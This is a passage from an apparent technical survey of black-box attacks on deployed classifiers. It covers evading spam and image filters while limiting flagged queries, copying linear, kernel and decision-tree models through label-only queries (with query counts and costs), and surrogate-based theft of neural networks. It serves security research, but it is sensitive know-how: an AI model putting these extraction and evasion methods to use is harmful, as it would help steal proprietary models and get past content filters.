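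Counting only flagged queries narrows some gaps between these attacks but doesn't change their ranking. OPT, for example, needs more than twice as many queries as the Boundary Attack but only 1.3 times as many flagged ones. The ranking changes once the attacks are redesigned to reduce flagged queries. Debenedetti and colleagues based their redesign on a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with only a few eggs to break. A binary search over 1,000 positions takes ten queries, about five of which are flagged. An attacker who starts on the safe side and moves one position at a time may need up to 1,000 queries, but only the last one is flagged. An attacker who accepts two flagged queries can take larger steps at first and finish within 45 queries.

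This works for measuring a distance along a line, where a single flagged query can locate the boundary to many binary digits. It does not work for the random probes that estimate a normal. Each probe is a separate yes-or-no question, and if half of them are flagged, the attacker learns only about two bits per flagged query. Attacks that use most of their queries to measure distances therefore have the most to gain. OPT uses 98 per cent of its queries for this, RayS 64 per cent and the ℓ₂ version of HopSkipJump only 7 per cent.

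As a result, OPT, which needs the most queries of all the attacks, makes fewer flagged queries than both Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump when Debenedetti and colleagues redesign it. The redesigned RayS offers the best trade-off. It makes 2.1 to 2.5 times fewer flagged queries than the original and 6 to 17 times fewer than HopSkipJump, but 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged ones. Redesigning HopSkipJump cuts its flagged queries by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 and raises its unflagged queries by a factor of 350 to 1,400. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that such a trade-off is worthwhile only if a flagged query is about a thousand times as bad for the attacker as an unflagged one.

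Near-optimal evasion also looks worse when blocked messages are counted. In Nelson and colleagues' corner test, the attacker learns that no message closer to the forbidden one will get through only when the filter has blocked every corner they still need to check. With 100 features, a single round can produce 200 blocked messages. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that searching outwards from the forbidden message makes the attacker's intentions easy to infer, and they leave secrecy out of their analysis. An attacker who wants to avoid being caught would do better to stop at the first version that is good enough.

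Two later papers criticise the redesigned attacks. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that they treat unflagged queries as almost free and can issue millions of them for every hundred flagged ones, which is also costly. It proposes attacks that minimise the total cost for any given ratio between the cost of a flagged query and that of an unflagged one. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that the attacks are still too conspicuous, because even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. The redesigned RayS needs somewhat fewer, roughly a hundred per image if one divides the 244 in the table by the reported savings, but these are still a hundred blocked uploads of variations on the same picture.

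## Copying simple classifiers with chosen queries

An attacker can evade a classifier after finding only one stretch of its boundary, but copying it requires locating the whole boundary. For linear classifiers, this still takes few queries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues copied one with 64 features using 900 label-only queries, which cost nine cents, and no attack could have succeeded with many fewer. Classifiers with curved or stepped boundaries are harder to copy, and label-only attacks on them tend to produce rough copies or take hundreds of thousands of queries.

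### From learning algorithm to attack

Chandrasekaran and colleagues (USENIX Security 2020) define an extraction experiment. A server holds a classifier *f*\* from a publicly known family *F*, such as all halfspaces with 64 features. The attacker does not know which member of *F* the server holds. The attacker sends up to *q* inputs, choosing each one after seeing the earlier answers, and the server returns the label *f*\*(*x*) for each input *x*. The attacker then outputs a copy, *f̂*. The experiment succeeds if Err(*f̂*) ≤ ε, where Err is a measure, fixed in advance, of how far the copy is from *f*\*.

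An attacker carries out an ε-extraction attack with complexity *q* and confidence γ if

Pr[Err(*f̂*) ≤ ε] ≥ γ for every *f*\* in *F*.

The probability comes from the attacker's random choices. The words "for every" make this definition demanding, since an attack that copies most filters but fails on a few odd ones doesn't meet it.

The paper's main theoretical claim, Observation 1, is about query synthesis, in which the learner may invent any input. If such a learner can use *q* queries to learn any member of *F* to within error ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, then there is an ε-extraction attack on *F* with complexity *q* and confidence 1 − δ.

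To prove this, we have the attacker run the learning algorithm. Whenever the algorithm needs the label of an input *x*, the attacker sends *x* to the API and feeds the answer back. The API returns *f*\*(*x*), which is what the algorithm's oracle would have returned. The algorithm's output is therefore within ε of the target with probability at least 1 − δ, and the attacker sends no more queries than the algorithm makes.

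The same argument doesn't cover pool-based learners, because their guarantees assume that the pool comes from the inputs the classifier receives in use. An attacker may have no such inputs.

Observation 1 is almost trivial to prove, but it means that decades of query-synthesis algorithms from learning theory can be used as attacks. For example, Kushilevitz and Mansour published one in 1993 for decision trees over yes-or-no features. The number of queries it needs grows only polynomially with the number of features, the size of the tree and 1/ε, so an attack that needs the same number of queries exists against any API that serves such a tree. An attack in this experiment is also a learning algorithm, so any lower bound on the number of queries that every learner needs applies to every attacker too.

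### Halving the set of possible models

Each answer rules out the models that would have given a different answer, and those that remain make up the version space. In the halving algorithm, an idealised strategy, the learner always picks a query on which the remaining models split evenly, so either answer eliminates half of them. Binary search for a threshold is the simplest case.

With two weights, the version space is a range of angles. Suppose a filter blocks a message if 2*a* + *b* > 0, where *a* and *b* measure how far the message's shares of sales words and capital letters are above or below average. The labels depend only on the direction of the weights (2, 1), which is 26.6 degrees above the *a* axis. Before the attacker's first query, all 360 degrees are possible.

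| Query (*a*, *b*) | Score | Answer | Directions still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | Blocked | −90° to 90° |
| (0, 1) | 1 | Blocked | 0° to 90° |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | Passed | 0° to 45° |
| (−0.38, 0.92) | 0.16 | Blocked | 22.5° to 45° |

The attacker chooses the next query at right angles to the middle of the remaining range, so the answer rules out half of it. Ten more queries chosen this way would narrow the range to about 0.02 degrees.

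With *d* features, the possible weight vectors, scaled to length 1, form the surface of a sphere in *d* dimensions. Each answer rules out the vectors on one side of a flat cut through the centre. After several hundred cuts, the vectors that remain (the version space) form an irregular patch with many sides, and finding a query that halves its area takes far too much computation. Learners have usually picked the best query from a pool instead, but the pool must grow in proportion to 1/ε, so an error ε of 0.0001 would require tens of thousands of inputs or more.

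Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang (2015), in *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis*, replace the irregular patch with an ellipsoid, a ball stretched by different amounts in different directions. Their algorithm starts with one input of each label and repeats three steps:

1. Find the largest ellipsoid of weight vectors that agree with every answer so far and whose centre, μ, has length 1.
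2. Build a query *x* at right angles to μ. Among all such queries, choose the one that lines up best with the ellipsoid's longest axes.
3. Send the query, and add the answer to the list of constraints.

The first step amounts to an optimisation problem:

maximise log det *S*, subject to *y*ᵢ(μ·*x*ᵢ) ≥ ‖*S* *x*ᵢ‖ for every past query *i*, and ‖μ‖ ≤ 1.

Here *y*ᵢ is the label of query *i* (+1 or −1), and *S* is a matrix that describes the ellipsoid's shape. det *S* grows with the ellipsoid's volume. The constraints keep the centre far enough on the correct side of every cut that no part of the ellipsoid crosses it. The problem is convex, so standard software can solve it quickly.

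A query *x* at right angles to the ellipsoid's centre μ splits the ellipsoid exactly in half. For any weight vector *w* in the ellipsoid, its mirror image through the centre, 2μ − *w*, is also in the ellipsoid. Since *x*·μ = 0, *x*·(2μ − *w*) = −*x*·*w*, so *w* and its mirror image give the query opposite labels. Either label therefore eliminates one vector from each pair.

The algorithm also uses the ellipsoid's axes, because halving the volume is not enough. If the ellipsoid is a metre long and a centimetre wide, cutting it lengthwise repeatedly brings its volume close to zero but leaves it a metre long, so the attacker remains just as unsure about one combination of weights. Cutting across the longest axis reduces the largest remaining uncertainty.

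A query that halves the ellipsoid doesn't necessarily halve the version space, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues don't prove how fast their method converges. In simulations with random weights and *d* = 25, 50 and 75 features, the error after *m* queries was about exp(−*m*/2*d*). With 25 features, the algorithm reached an error of 0.0001 with less than 3 per cent of the queries that uncertainty sampling needed. Uncertainty sampling here meant choosing a random query at right angles to the current estimate of the weights, so nearly all of the gain came from choosing the right axis. An attacker who doesn't want to wait for each reply can also send several queries at once, one for each of the longest axes, and the error still falls exponentially.

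The algorithm assumes that the boundary passes through the origin, but the earlier spam filter's boundary does not. An attacker can handle this by treating the threshold as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1. Only the direction of a query affects its label, so they can rescale any invented query until the extra feature equals 1, and reverse the answer if the scaling factor was negative. This works only if the API accepts the rescaled query, which may contain very large or negative values.

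### Nine cents for 64 features

Chandrasekaran and colleagues ran this algorithm against halfspaces trained on standard datasets. They measured geometric error, which is the straight-line distance ‖*w* − *w*\*‖ between the copy's weights and the target's, after scaling both to length 1. Their largest target had 64 features and came from a dataset of handwritten digits. The attack needed 900 queries to reduce this target's error to 0.0001, which corresponds to an angle of 0.006 degrees between the two boundaries. At Amazon's price, those queries cost $0.09. Every run finished in under two minutes.

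Knowing the smallest number of queries that could be enough helps in judging whether 900 is a lot. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues cite a proof that any method needs on the order of *d* log(1/ε) queries. Neither paper gives a figure for this case, but one can be worked out with a simple count.

After *q* queries, the attacker has *q* one-bit answers, which can come out in at most 2^*q* ways. The attack can therefore end in at most 2^*q* different copies. Each copy is good enough only for targets within a distance ε of it, and these targets make up less than ε^(*d*−1) of the sphere. (The exponent is *d* − 1 because the surface of a sphere has one dimension fewer than the space around it.) To have a good copy ready for every possible target, the attack needs at least (1/ε)^(*d*−1) copies. This gives

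*q* ≥ (*d* − 1) · log₂(1/ε) = 63 × 13.29 ≈ 837.

The attack used about 8 per cent more than this. To do much better, an attacker would have to get more than one bit from each answer or know something about the weights in advance, for example that most of them are zero.

The minimum number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of features, so extra features protect a linear model less than one might hope. For a filter with 290,000 features, like Lowd and Meek's, the minimum for a geometric error of 0.01 is about 1.9 million queries, which would cost about $190 at the same price.

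The figure of 900 depends on information a real attacker wouldn't have, because the experiment compared each estimate with the true weights and stopped as soon as the distance fell below the target. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tried a rule that an attacker could use, stopping once the estimate had barely changed for 20 rounds. On the digits model, this rule stopped the attack after 503 queries with an error of 0.0073, whereas reaching an error of 0.001 took 700. On a smaller model trained on wine data, it stopped after 130 queries with an error of 0.0012, and reaching 0.001 took 135. The rule tends to stop too early, but at a hundredth of a cent per query, an attacker can afford a few hundred more.

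The paper also compares Lowd and Meek's method, which measures one weight at a time by line search, with a second query-synthesis algorithm called dimension coupling. Dimension coupling splits a problem with *d* features into *d* − 1 smaller ones and combines the results. The last column is calculated from the ratios the paper reports.

| Dataset | Lowd and Meek: queries | Geometric error | Angle between boundaries | Dimension coupling: queries to reach an error of 0.01 |
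|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 189 | 0.071 | 4° | about 113 |
| Breast cancer | 940 | 0.162 | 9° | about 295 |
| Digits | 1,879 | 0.665 | 39° | about 717 |

Lowd and Meek's method took more queries and gave much worse copies. One reason is that the number of queries grows as *d* log(1/(*a*ε)), where *a* is the smallest weight as a share of the length of the weight vector, so a single tiny weight increases the number needed for the guarantee. The comparison is somewhat unfair, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge, because Lowd and Meek wanted to disguise one message with little change and didn't design their method to minimise geometric error.

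### Kernel classifiers

A support vector machine (SVM) with a kernel labels an input by comparing it with stored training examples. It computes a score

*ŷ*(*x*) = Σᵢ αᵢ *K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) + *b*

and returns the sign of the score as the label. The *x*ᵢ are the stored examples, the αᵢ are their weights, and the kernel *K* measures how similar two inputs are. With the popular radial basis function (RBF) kernel, similarity fades with distance, so the boundary can curve around clusters of examples.

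Some kernel classifiers are equivalent to linear classifiers on transformed features. Suppose a filter with one feature, *x*, blocks everything between 0.2 and 0.6. No single threshold on *x* can do this, but the rule is equivalent to *x*² − 0.8*x* + 0.12 < 0, which is linear in *x* and *x*². An attacker could run the halfspace attack on these two features if every query matched a real input, but many don't. For example, no input has *x* = 0.5 and *x*² = 0.9. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that earlier work had overlooked this problem. The problem is worse for the RBF kernel because it corresponds to infinitely many transformed features.

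The alternative is to train a surrogate and improve it where it is weakest. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues introduced such an attack, called adaptive retraining. The attacker labels some random inputs through the API, trains a surrogate on them, looks for new inputs near the boundary, queries those and retrains. According to Chandrasekaran and colleagues, the attacker finds the inputs near the boundary by binary search, and each step can require a query.

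Their own version moves the search onto the attacker's computer. It follows the usual pool-based procedure, except that the attacker generates a new pool of random inputs in each round. The attacker computes the surrogate's score for every input, which requires no queries, and then queries only the one whose score is closest to zero, where the surrogate is least sure. Both versions assume that the attacker knows the kernel's settings or can find them by trying a range of values.

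| Dataset | Adaptive retraining: queries | Accuracy | Least certain input: queries | Accuracy | Reduction in queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 11,301 | 98.5% | 1,001 | 94.5% | 11-fold |
| Breast cancer | 1,101 | 99.3% | 119 | 96.4% | 9-fold |
| Adult | 10,901 | 97.0% | 48 | 98.2% | 227-fold |
| Diabetes | 901 | 98.5% | 166 | 94.8% | 5-fold |

On three of the four datasets, the copies made with fewer queries were 3 to 4 percentage points less accurate than those made by adaptive retraining. Error rates more than tripled on two of them, from 1.5 to 5.5 per cent on the mushroom data and from 0.7 to 3.6 per cent on the breast cancer data. Chandrasekaran and colleagues call the accuracy "comparable", but the table doesn't show how many queries adaptive retraining would have needed to reach the same lower accuracy. Some of the reduction in queries may come simply from stopping sooner.

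The new method did better on both counts only on Adult, a dataset about people's incomes, and even that result needs some caution. Forty-eight one-bit answers can't describe a complicated boundary, so most of the test inputs probably lay far from the boundary or in one dominant class. The "accuracy" in this table is probably fidelity. A decision tree used as a target in the same paper gave the true labels for only 81.2 per cent of the Adult data, and a copy of an SVM is unlikely to have matched them 98.2 per cent of the time.

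### Decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the share of capital letters exceeds 0.3, and each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds a label. The boundary is made of flat pieces that meet at right angles. An attacker who sees only labels has trouble telling the leaves apart, because a tree with two labels can have hundreds of leaves.

The usual comparison is with path-finding, an older attack that relies on the API to identify the leaf an input reached and to answer queries with some features missing. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found few services that offered this much, so they tried to use only labels. They applied importance-weighted active learning to a stream of random inputs, deciding for each one whether its label was worth a query.

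For each input, the algorithm compares the current best tree with the best alternative that gives the input a different label. If the alternative fits the labels collected so far almost as well, the attacker queries the input. If it fits much worse, they query the input only with a small probability *p*, and if they do, they count the answer 1/*p* times. For example, if the attacker had a one in ten chance of querying an input, they count its answer ten times to make up for the similar inputs they skipped.

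| Dataset | Path-finding: queries | Labels only: queries | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 18,323 | 244,188 | 81.2% | 80.2% |
| Steak | 5,205 | 1,334 | 52.1% | 73.1% |
| Iris | 246 | 361 | 86.8% | 89.4% |
| GSS happiness | 18,907 | 254,892 | 79.0% | 79.3% |

For two of the four trees, the attack took about 13 times as many queries as path-finding. This would cost only about $25 per tree at Amazon's price for other models, but a quarter of a million queries is a lot of traffic. The attack needs so many partly because it uses random inputs. If a leaf covers one in 100,000 of them, the attacker has to generate about 100,000 before one lands there.

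The accuracy columns are also a poor guide to how closely the copies match their targets. On the steak data, the copy's accuracy was 21 percentage points higher than the target's, so the two must have disagreed on at least 21 per cent of inputs. The near-identical figures in other rows could hide disagreements too, because two trees can be equally accurate but make mistakes on different inputs.

In *TrEEStealer*, Sander, Rabich and colleagues (2026) measured fidelity directly. They ran path-finding on eight classification trees without any extra information from the API and compared it with their own attack, which also observes whether the program goes left or right at each question.

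| Dataset | Leaves | Path-finding, labels only: queries | Fidelity | With left–right observations: queries for a fidelity of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 9 | 24 | 95% | 55 |
| Parkinson's | 17 | 407 | 89% | 296 |
| Musk | 116 | 9,386 | 84% | 9,858 |
| Spam | 207 | 3,305 | 82% | 12,165 |
| Breast cancer | 20 | 597 | 81% | 305 |
| Heart | 26 | 438 | 73% | 1,534 |
| EEG | 227 | 3,612 | 64% | 5,896 |
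| Diabetes | 126 | 193 | 54% | 6,508 |

With only labels, path-finding stalls because it cannot distinguish leaves that have the same label, so it misses the splits between them. On the diabetes tree, which has two classes, the copy was barely better than random guessing.

An ordinary customer can't make the left–right observations. Sander and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the operating system, or the software that runs virtual machines, on the computer that hosts the tree, and who watches the processor's branching. Their results are a warning to companies that rely on protected hardware in someone else's data centre, but don't make a label-only API more dangerous. Sander and colleagues also judge that importance-weighted active learning is only slightly more accurate than path-finding and needs even more queries. Observation 1 guarantees an efficient attack on trees with yes-or-no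 features, but these experiments show no label-only attack that copies the trees companies actually deploy both exactly and with few queries.

### When copying stops being cheap

The halfspace attack assumes that the target is a halfspace. If it's a decision tree, the answers will eventually be inconsistent with every possible set of weights, leaving the version space empty. Chandrasekaran and colleagues mention this as a possible defence and say it's unclear how query synthesis would perform against it.

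*Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2025) describes an efficient query-synthesis algorithm that works even if no halfspace fits the target perfectly. If the best halfspace disagrees with the target on a fraction opt of inputs, the one the algorithm learns disagrees on at most a constant multiple of opt, plus ε. An attacker who wrongly assumes that the target is linear can therefore still copy it fairly well if it is nearly linear, though the wrong assumption limits the copy's accuracy. The guarantee assumes that inputs follow a normal distribution, which real data may not.

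A tiny geometric error doesn't guarantee a good copy either. If inputs are spread evenly in all directions, an error of 0.0001 means that the copy and the target disagree on about one input in 31,000. But suppose a filter blocks a message if *s* + 0.0001*L* > 1, where *s* is the share of sales words and *L* is the message length in characters. A copy that uses 0.0002 instead of 0.0001 has a geometric error of only 0.00007. For a message with *s* = 0.3 and 5,000 characters, the target computes 0.8 and lets it through, while the copy computes 1.3 and blocks it. An attacker can avoid this by first rescaling the features to similar ranges, but this requires knowing what typical inputs look like. Conversely, even a crude copy gives the right labels if all real inputs lie far from the boundary.

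For some targets, such as the earlier example of a sliver cut from a circle, active learning saves no queries. Black, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data*, restate a version of this example that Dasgupta published in 2004, with *n* separate points on the circle. A straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, so a learner who may query only these points has to query them all in the worst case.

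This bound protects an API only if the attacker can't invent inputs. If they can query points on a circle 100 times as large, the line that cut off one point of the small circle has almost half of the large circle beyond it. A few random queries then find both labels, and binary search locates the line. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that querying very distant points works, but that even a tiny amount of noise in the labels can defeat it. The method also fails if the API rejects implausible values, and some features, such as the share of capital letters, have no distant values.

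Black and colleagues give a similar example for trees with two questions. The points lie on a diagonal line, (*i*, −*i*), and the tree returns a positive label only if the first feature is at least some number *t* and the second is at least −*t*. Only one point on the diagonal meets both conditions. With a million points, a learner that can query only these points may need a million queries. An attacker who can invent inputs can set the second feature high enough that its condition always holds, then find *t* with about 20 queries.

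Diakonikolas and colleagues show how large the gap between the two kinds of access can be for halfspaces with a threshold. Let *p* be the share of inputs in the rarer class. With a pool of any realistic size, the learner needs roughly *d*/*p* labels, hardly fewer than in passive learning. In high dimensions, random inputs are nearly at right angles, so finding one blocked message barely helps the learner predict which others the filter blocks. The learner has to find about *d* blocked messages, and each takes about 1/*p* queries to find.

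An attacker who invents queries needs roughly 1/*p* + *d* of them, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a filter that has 100 features and blocks one input in 1,000, that is about 1,100 queries instead of 100,000. Most of the 1,100 are needed to find a first blocked input, so an attacker who already has a few typical blocked inputs needs only a number of queries roughly proportional to *d*.

An attacker who cannot invent inputs can still use fewer queries if they know more about the model. Black and colleagues consider halfspaces whose boundary normal is one of *D* known directions. The simplest example is a rule that compares one unknown feature with an unknown threshold, such as "flag payments above a certain amount". Running a separate binary search for each feature takes on the order of *D* log *n* queries on a pool of *n* inputs. Their algorithm instead chooses queries that help with all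 the searches at once. Every few queries either rule out a direction or shrink the pool of undecided inputs by a constant factor. This takes on the order of *D* + log *n* queries, and they prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Ignoring constants, an attacker with a million real payment records and 100 candidate features would need about 120 queries instead of 2,000.

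## Copying neural networks with chosen queries

Choosing queries carefully helps much less against a deep neural network than against a linear classifier. For an image classifier, it usually raises the copy's agreement with the original by only a few percentage points over sending the same number of randomly picked photographs. Having realistic photographs to send matters far more. An attacker can still use a copy that gets many ordinary inputs wrong to create inputs that fool the original.

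### Too many candidates to track

The halfspace attack can track the version space because it is a single convex patch of weights, which an ellipsoid can approximate. A neural network's version space generally doesn't have this shape. A network consists of layers of units, and each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. In the common design, called ReLU, the unit outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

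Suppose a tiny network has one hidden unit that outputs *s*, the share of sales words, and another that outputs *c*, the share of capitals. Its final layer gives them weights of 2 and 1, so the network computes 2*s* + *c*, like the earlier spam filter. Swapping the two units together with their final weights produces a different list of weights but the same function. Averaging the two lists makes both units output (*s* + *c*)/2 and both final weights 1.5, so the network computes 1.5*s* + 1.5*c*. Because the midpoint between two correct models can be wrong, the centre of an ellipsoid is no longer a meaningful estimate of the weights.

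A layer of 100 units can be reordered in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways without changing the function it computes. An attacker can't simply merge these duplicates. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* shows that testing whether two networks compute the same function is NP-hard, even with both sets of weights. The proof builds two networks that differ only on inputs that solve a subset sum problem, the same problem that protected Lowd and Meek's Boolean filters.

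The same paper constructs networks with behaviour that is hard to find through queries. A network with nine hidden units, whose input coordinates each take 256 values, can output zero on all but one in 256³ (16.8 million) of its inputs. Finding a nonzero output can take millions of queries, however the attacker chooses them. Trained networks are unlikely to look like this, but the example shows that no attack can be guaranteed to copy every network with few queries.

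### The surrogate loop

Attackers therefore train a single surrogate, or a handful, and use its doubts to guess which answers would be informative. The usual loop has five steps:

1. Send the target a small set of seed inputs and record its labels.
2. Train the surrogate on all the labels collected so far.
3. Run the surrogate on a large number of candidate inputs and score each one by how useful its label would be. This costs no queries.
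4. Send the best-scoring candidates to the target.
5. Add the new labels to the training set, retrain the surrogate, and return to step 3 until the query budget runs out.

The attacker may draw the candidates from a fixed pool or synthesise them. Because retraining a network is slow, attackers send hundreds or thousands of queries per round, whereas the halfspace attack can update after every answer.

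The scores in step 3 depend on a selection rule. Write *p*ⱼ(*x*) for the probability that the surrogate gives class *j* on input *x*. Uncertainty sampling picks the inputs with the highest entropy,

*H*(*x*) = −Σⱼ *p*ⱼ(*x*) log *p*ⱼ(*x*),

or those with the smallest margin, which is the gap between the two highest probabilities:

*M*(*x*) = *p*₍₁₎(*x*) − *p*₍₂₎(*x*).

These rules agree when there are two classes but can differ when there are more. Suppose the surrogate gives three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for one input, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for another. The first input has an entropy of 0.69 and a margin of 0, and the second has an entropy of 1.09 and a margin of 0.1. Choosing the highest entropy selects the second input, where the surrogate is uncertain among all three classes, while choosing the smallest margin selects the first, which lies on the surrogate's boundary between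 two classes.

Both rules can fill a batch with near-duplicates, since inputs that resemble each other tend to be uncertain together. Coverage rules avoid this. The k-center rule repeatedly picks the input farthest from everything already chosen,

*x*\* = argmaxₓ min_{*z* ∈ *C*} ‖*p*(*x*) − *p*(*z*)‖²,

where *C* contains the inputs already labelled or selected and *p*(*x*) is the surrogate's full list of probabilities. Distance here is between the surrogate's outputs rather than between raw pixels.

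An attacker can also measure how close an input lies to the surrogate's boundary, which is the approach that Ducoffe and Precioso introduced for ordinary active learning. An algorithm called DeepFool treats the surrogate as flat near *x*, steps to where the flat boundary would be, and repeats until the label changes. If it stops at *x̂*, the score is

α(*x*) = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²,

and the attacker queries the inputs with the smallest α.

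The last rule uses disagreement. The attacker trains *m* surrogates from different random starting weights and counts the votes *v*ⱼ(*x*) for each class. Settles's survey calls this query by committee, and one way to score the votes is their entropy:

*V*(*x*) = −Σⱼ (*v*ⱼ(*x*)/*m*) log(*v*ⱼ(*x*)/*m*).

This method comes closest to the halving algorithm because the committee is a small sample of the networks that fit the answers. An evenly split vote therefore suggests that either label would eliminate many of those networks. The method multiplies the attacker's computation by *m* but needs no extra queries.

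All of these rules rely on the surrogate having low confidence where its predictions are wrong. If it is confidently wrong about some region, an attacker following the rules will never query that region, as happened in Dasgupta's example with the four clusters.

### Papernot's substitute

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues gave the first practical demonstration of this loop against remotely hosted neural networks. Their attacker sees only labels and has no large dataset. They first trained a surrogate on random-noise queries, but it learned nothing useful, probably because noise looks nothing like real inputs.

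Instead, they start with about a hundred realistic images and make a new one from each. If the target gives image *x* the label *y*, and *F*_y is the surrogate's score for that label, the new image is

*x*′ = *x* + λ · sign(∂*F*_y(*x*)/∂*x*).

The derivatives, which form a row of the Jacobian matrix, measure how the surrogate's score responds to each pixel. The attacker moves every pixel up or down by λ, 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The attacker then queries the classifier with the new images, retrains the surrogate, and repeats the step on the enlarged set. The set doubles each time, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

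The formula raises the surrogate's score for the label the target just gave, so at first it moves images away from the boundary. Papernot and colleagues found that reversing the sign of λ every few rounds raised a surrogate's agreement with a neural network target after nine rounds from 78 to 89 per cent. They suggest that the reversal stops images from piling up at the limits of the brightness scale, but queries that move towards the boundary may also have helped.

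Papernot and colleagues uploaded handwritten digits to three commercial services, let each service train a classifier, and attacked the resulting classifier without knowing its design. MetaMind's network was 95 per cent accurate. One surrogate, started from 150 standard test digits, was only 81 per cent accurate, and another, started from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad, was only 67 per cent accurate. The researchers then altered 10,000 test digits to fool each surrogate, changing every pixel by 0.3. MetaMind's network mislabelled 84 per cent of the digits altered to fool the first surrogate and 79 per cent of those altered to fool the second.

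They compared neural network surrogates with logistic regression, a simple linear model, in attacks on Amazon and Google. The table gives the percentage of altered digits that each service mislabelled. In the runs with 2,000 queries, they reversed the sign of λ periodically and limited how many new images each round produced.

| Training queries | Amazon, network surrogate | Amazon, linear surrogate | Google, network surrogate | Google, linear surrogate |
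|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.4 | 96.2 | 84.5 | 88.9 |
| 2,000 | 95.7 | 95.8 | 91.6 | 97.7 |
| 6,400 | 96.8 | 96.4 | 97.2 | 92.1 |

Amazon's model was a logistic regression, which explains why the linear surrogate did so well after 800 queries. These were also easy targets by later standards. A change of 0.3 is about 77 of the 255 brightness steps, which is plainly visible, though the digits remain readable.

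### ActiveThief

The attack by Papernot and colleagues needs a few images from the target's own domain. In *ActiveThief*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020) assume that the attacker has no data from that domain and uses whatever is publicly available. Their pool is 120,000 unlabeled, shrunken ImageNet photographs for image classifiers and 89,000 pieces of Wikipedia text for text classifiers. They use the same photographs to copy classifiers of digits, everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs.

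The attacker uses 10 per cent of the query budget for random seeds, 20 per cent for checking the surrogate, and the remaining 70 per cent over ten rounds. The target returns only labels, and the surrogate has the same architecture as the target. Pal and colleagues measure agreement, meaning fidelity on the target's own test data. The table shows agreement in per cent for random selection and the k-center rule.

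| Target | 10,000 queries: random | k-center | 20,000 queries: random | k-center | 30,000 queries: random | k-center | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 91.6 | 95.8 | 95.9 | 96.5 | 97.4 | 98.0 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.8 | 64.2 | 71.4 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 78.3 | 85.0 |
| Traffic signs | 67.7 | 70.9 | 79.5 | 83.6 | 83.8 | 85.9 | 93.7 |
| Short film reviews | 76.5 | 77.1 | 79.5 | 82.0 | 82.4 | 84.0 | 86.2 |
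| IMDB film reviews | 71.7 | 77.7 | 74.7 | 80.2 | 79.2 | 82.9 | 86.4 |
| News topics | 74.5 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 84.2 | 84.2 | 86.0 | 90.1 |

Pal and colleagues also tested budgets of 15,000 and 25,000 queries. Across all thirty comparisons, k-center beat random selection 28 times, by an average of about two percentage points. It helped most consistently on traffic signs, where 20,000 chosen queries matched 30,000 random ones. For images, shortlisting inputs close to the surrogate's boundary and then picking a spread-out subset won more often than any single rule. Selecting by entropy alone did worse than random selection in six of the fifteen image experiments.

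A two-point gain is small compared with the noise. On the IMDB reviews, random selection scored 78.8 per cent with 15,000 queries but 74.7 per cent with 20,000. More data shouldn't make a copy worse, so single results evidently vary by several points. The gain's consistency across datasets suggests that it is real, but its size is uncertain.

The choice of pool mattered far more. Agreement on CIFAR-10 was 10.6 per cent with 100,000 queries of random noise, about what guessing among ten classes would give, but 63.8 per cent with only 10,000 randomly picked photographs.

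### Later measurements

Progress since then is hard to judge because papers measure different things. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate these attacks, found that no single measure of success, whether accuracy, fidelity or transfer, was reported for every earlier attack. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations, does not rank extraction methods across papers and instead recommends plotting fidelity against the number of queries while holding everything else fixed.

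*Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) comes close to that recommendation, though for a linear target. The target and the surrogate were both logistic regressions that predicted people's incomes from 68 features, and the active attacker queried the inputs for which the surrogate's predictions were least certain. The figures are averages over 20 runs.

| Queries | Disagreement with target, random | Disagreement with target, active |
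|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19.2% | 18.5% |
| 200 | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 0.02% |

Here the advantage grows with the budget, from almost nothing to a factor of 25, whereas in ActiveThief it stays flat or shrinks. A plausible reason is that a linear surrogate can match a linear target exactly, so each query near the boundary improves the surrogate's estimate of the entire boundary. A deep network's boundary has many separate stretches, and a label near one provides little information about the others.

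Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, reran Papernot's attack and some of its descendants, each with 100 real images to start from and 102,400 label-only queries. Their baseline does not use the surrogate and instead randomly shifts the brightness or colour balance of known images. Against ordinary networks, Papernot's method reached 96.1 per cent agreement on digits, compared with 83.4 per cent for the baseline, and 77.5 per cent on pictures of clothing, compared with 72.8 per cent. On CIFAR-10 the baseline did better, reaching 30.7 per cent compared with 24.4 per cent for Papernot's method.

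The surrogate's guidance can add 13 points on an easy task and lower the score on a harder one. The baseline uses brightness shifts rather than random selection from a pool, so these gaps also reflect how little variety those shifts add. Every method does poorly on CIFAR-10. Pal and colleagues' attacker got more than twice the agreement with a tenth of the queries. The two papers used different networks, but most of the difference probably comes from sending thousands of distinct photographs instead of variations on a hundred.

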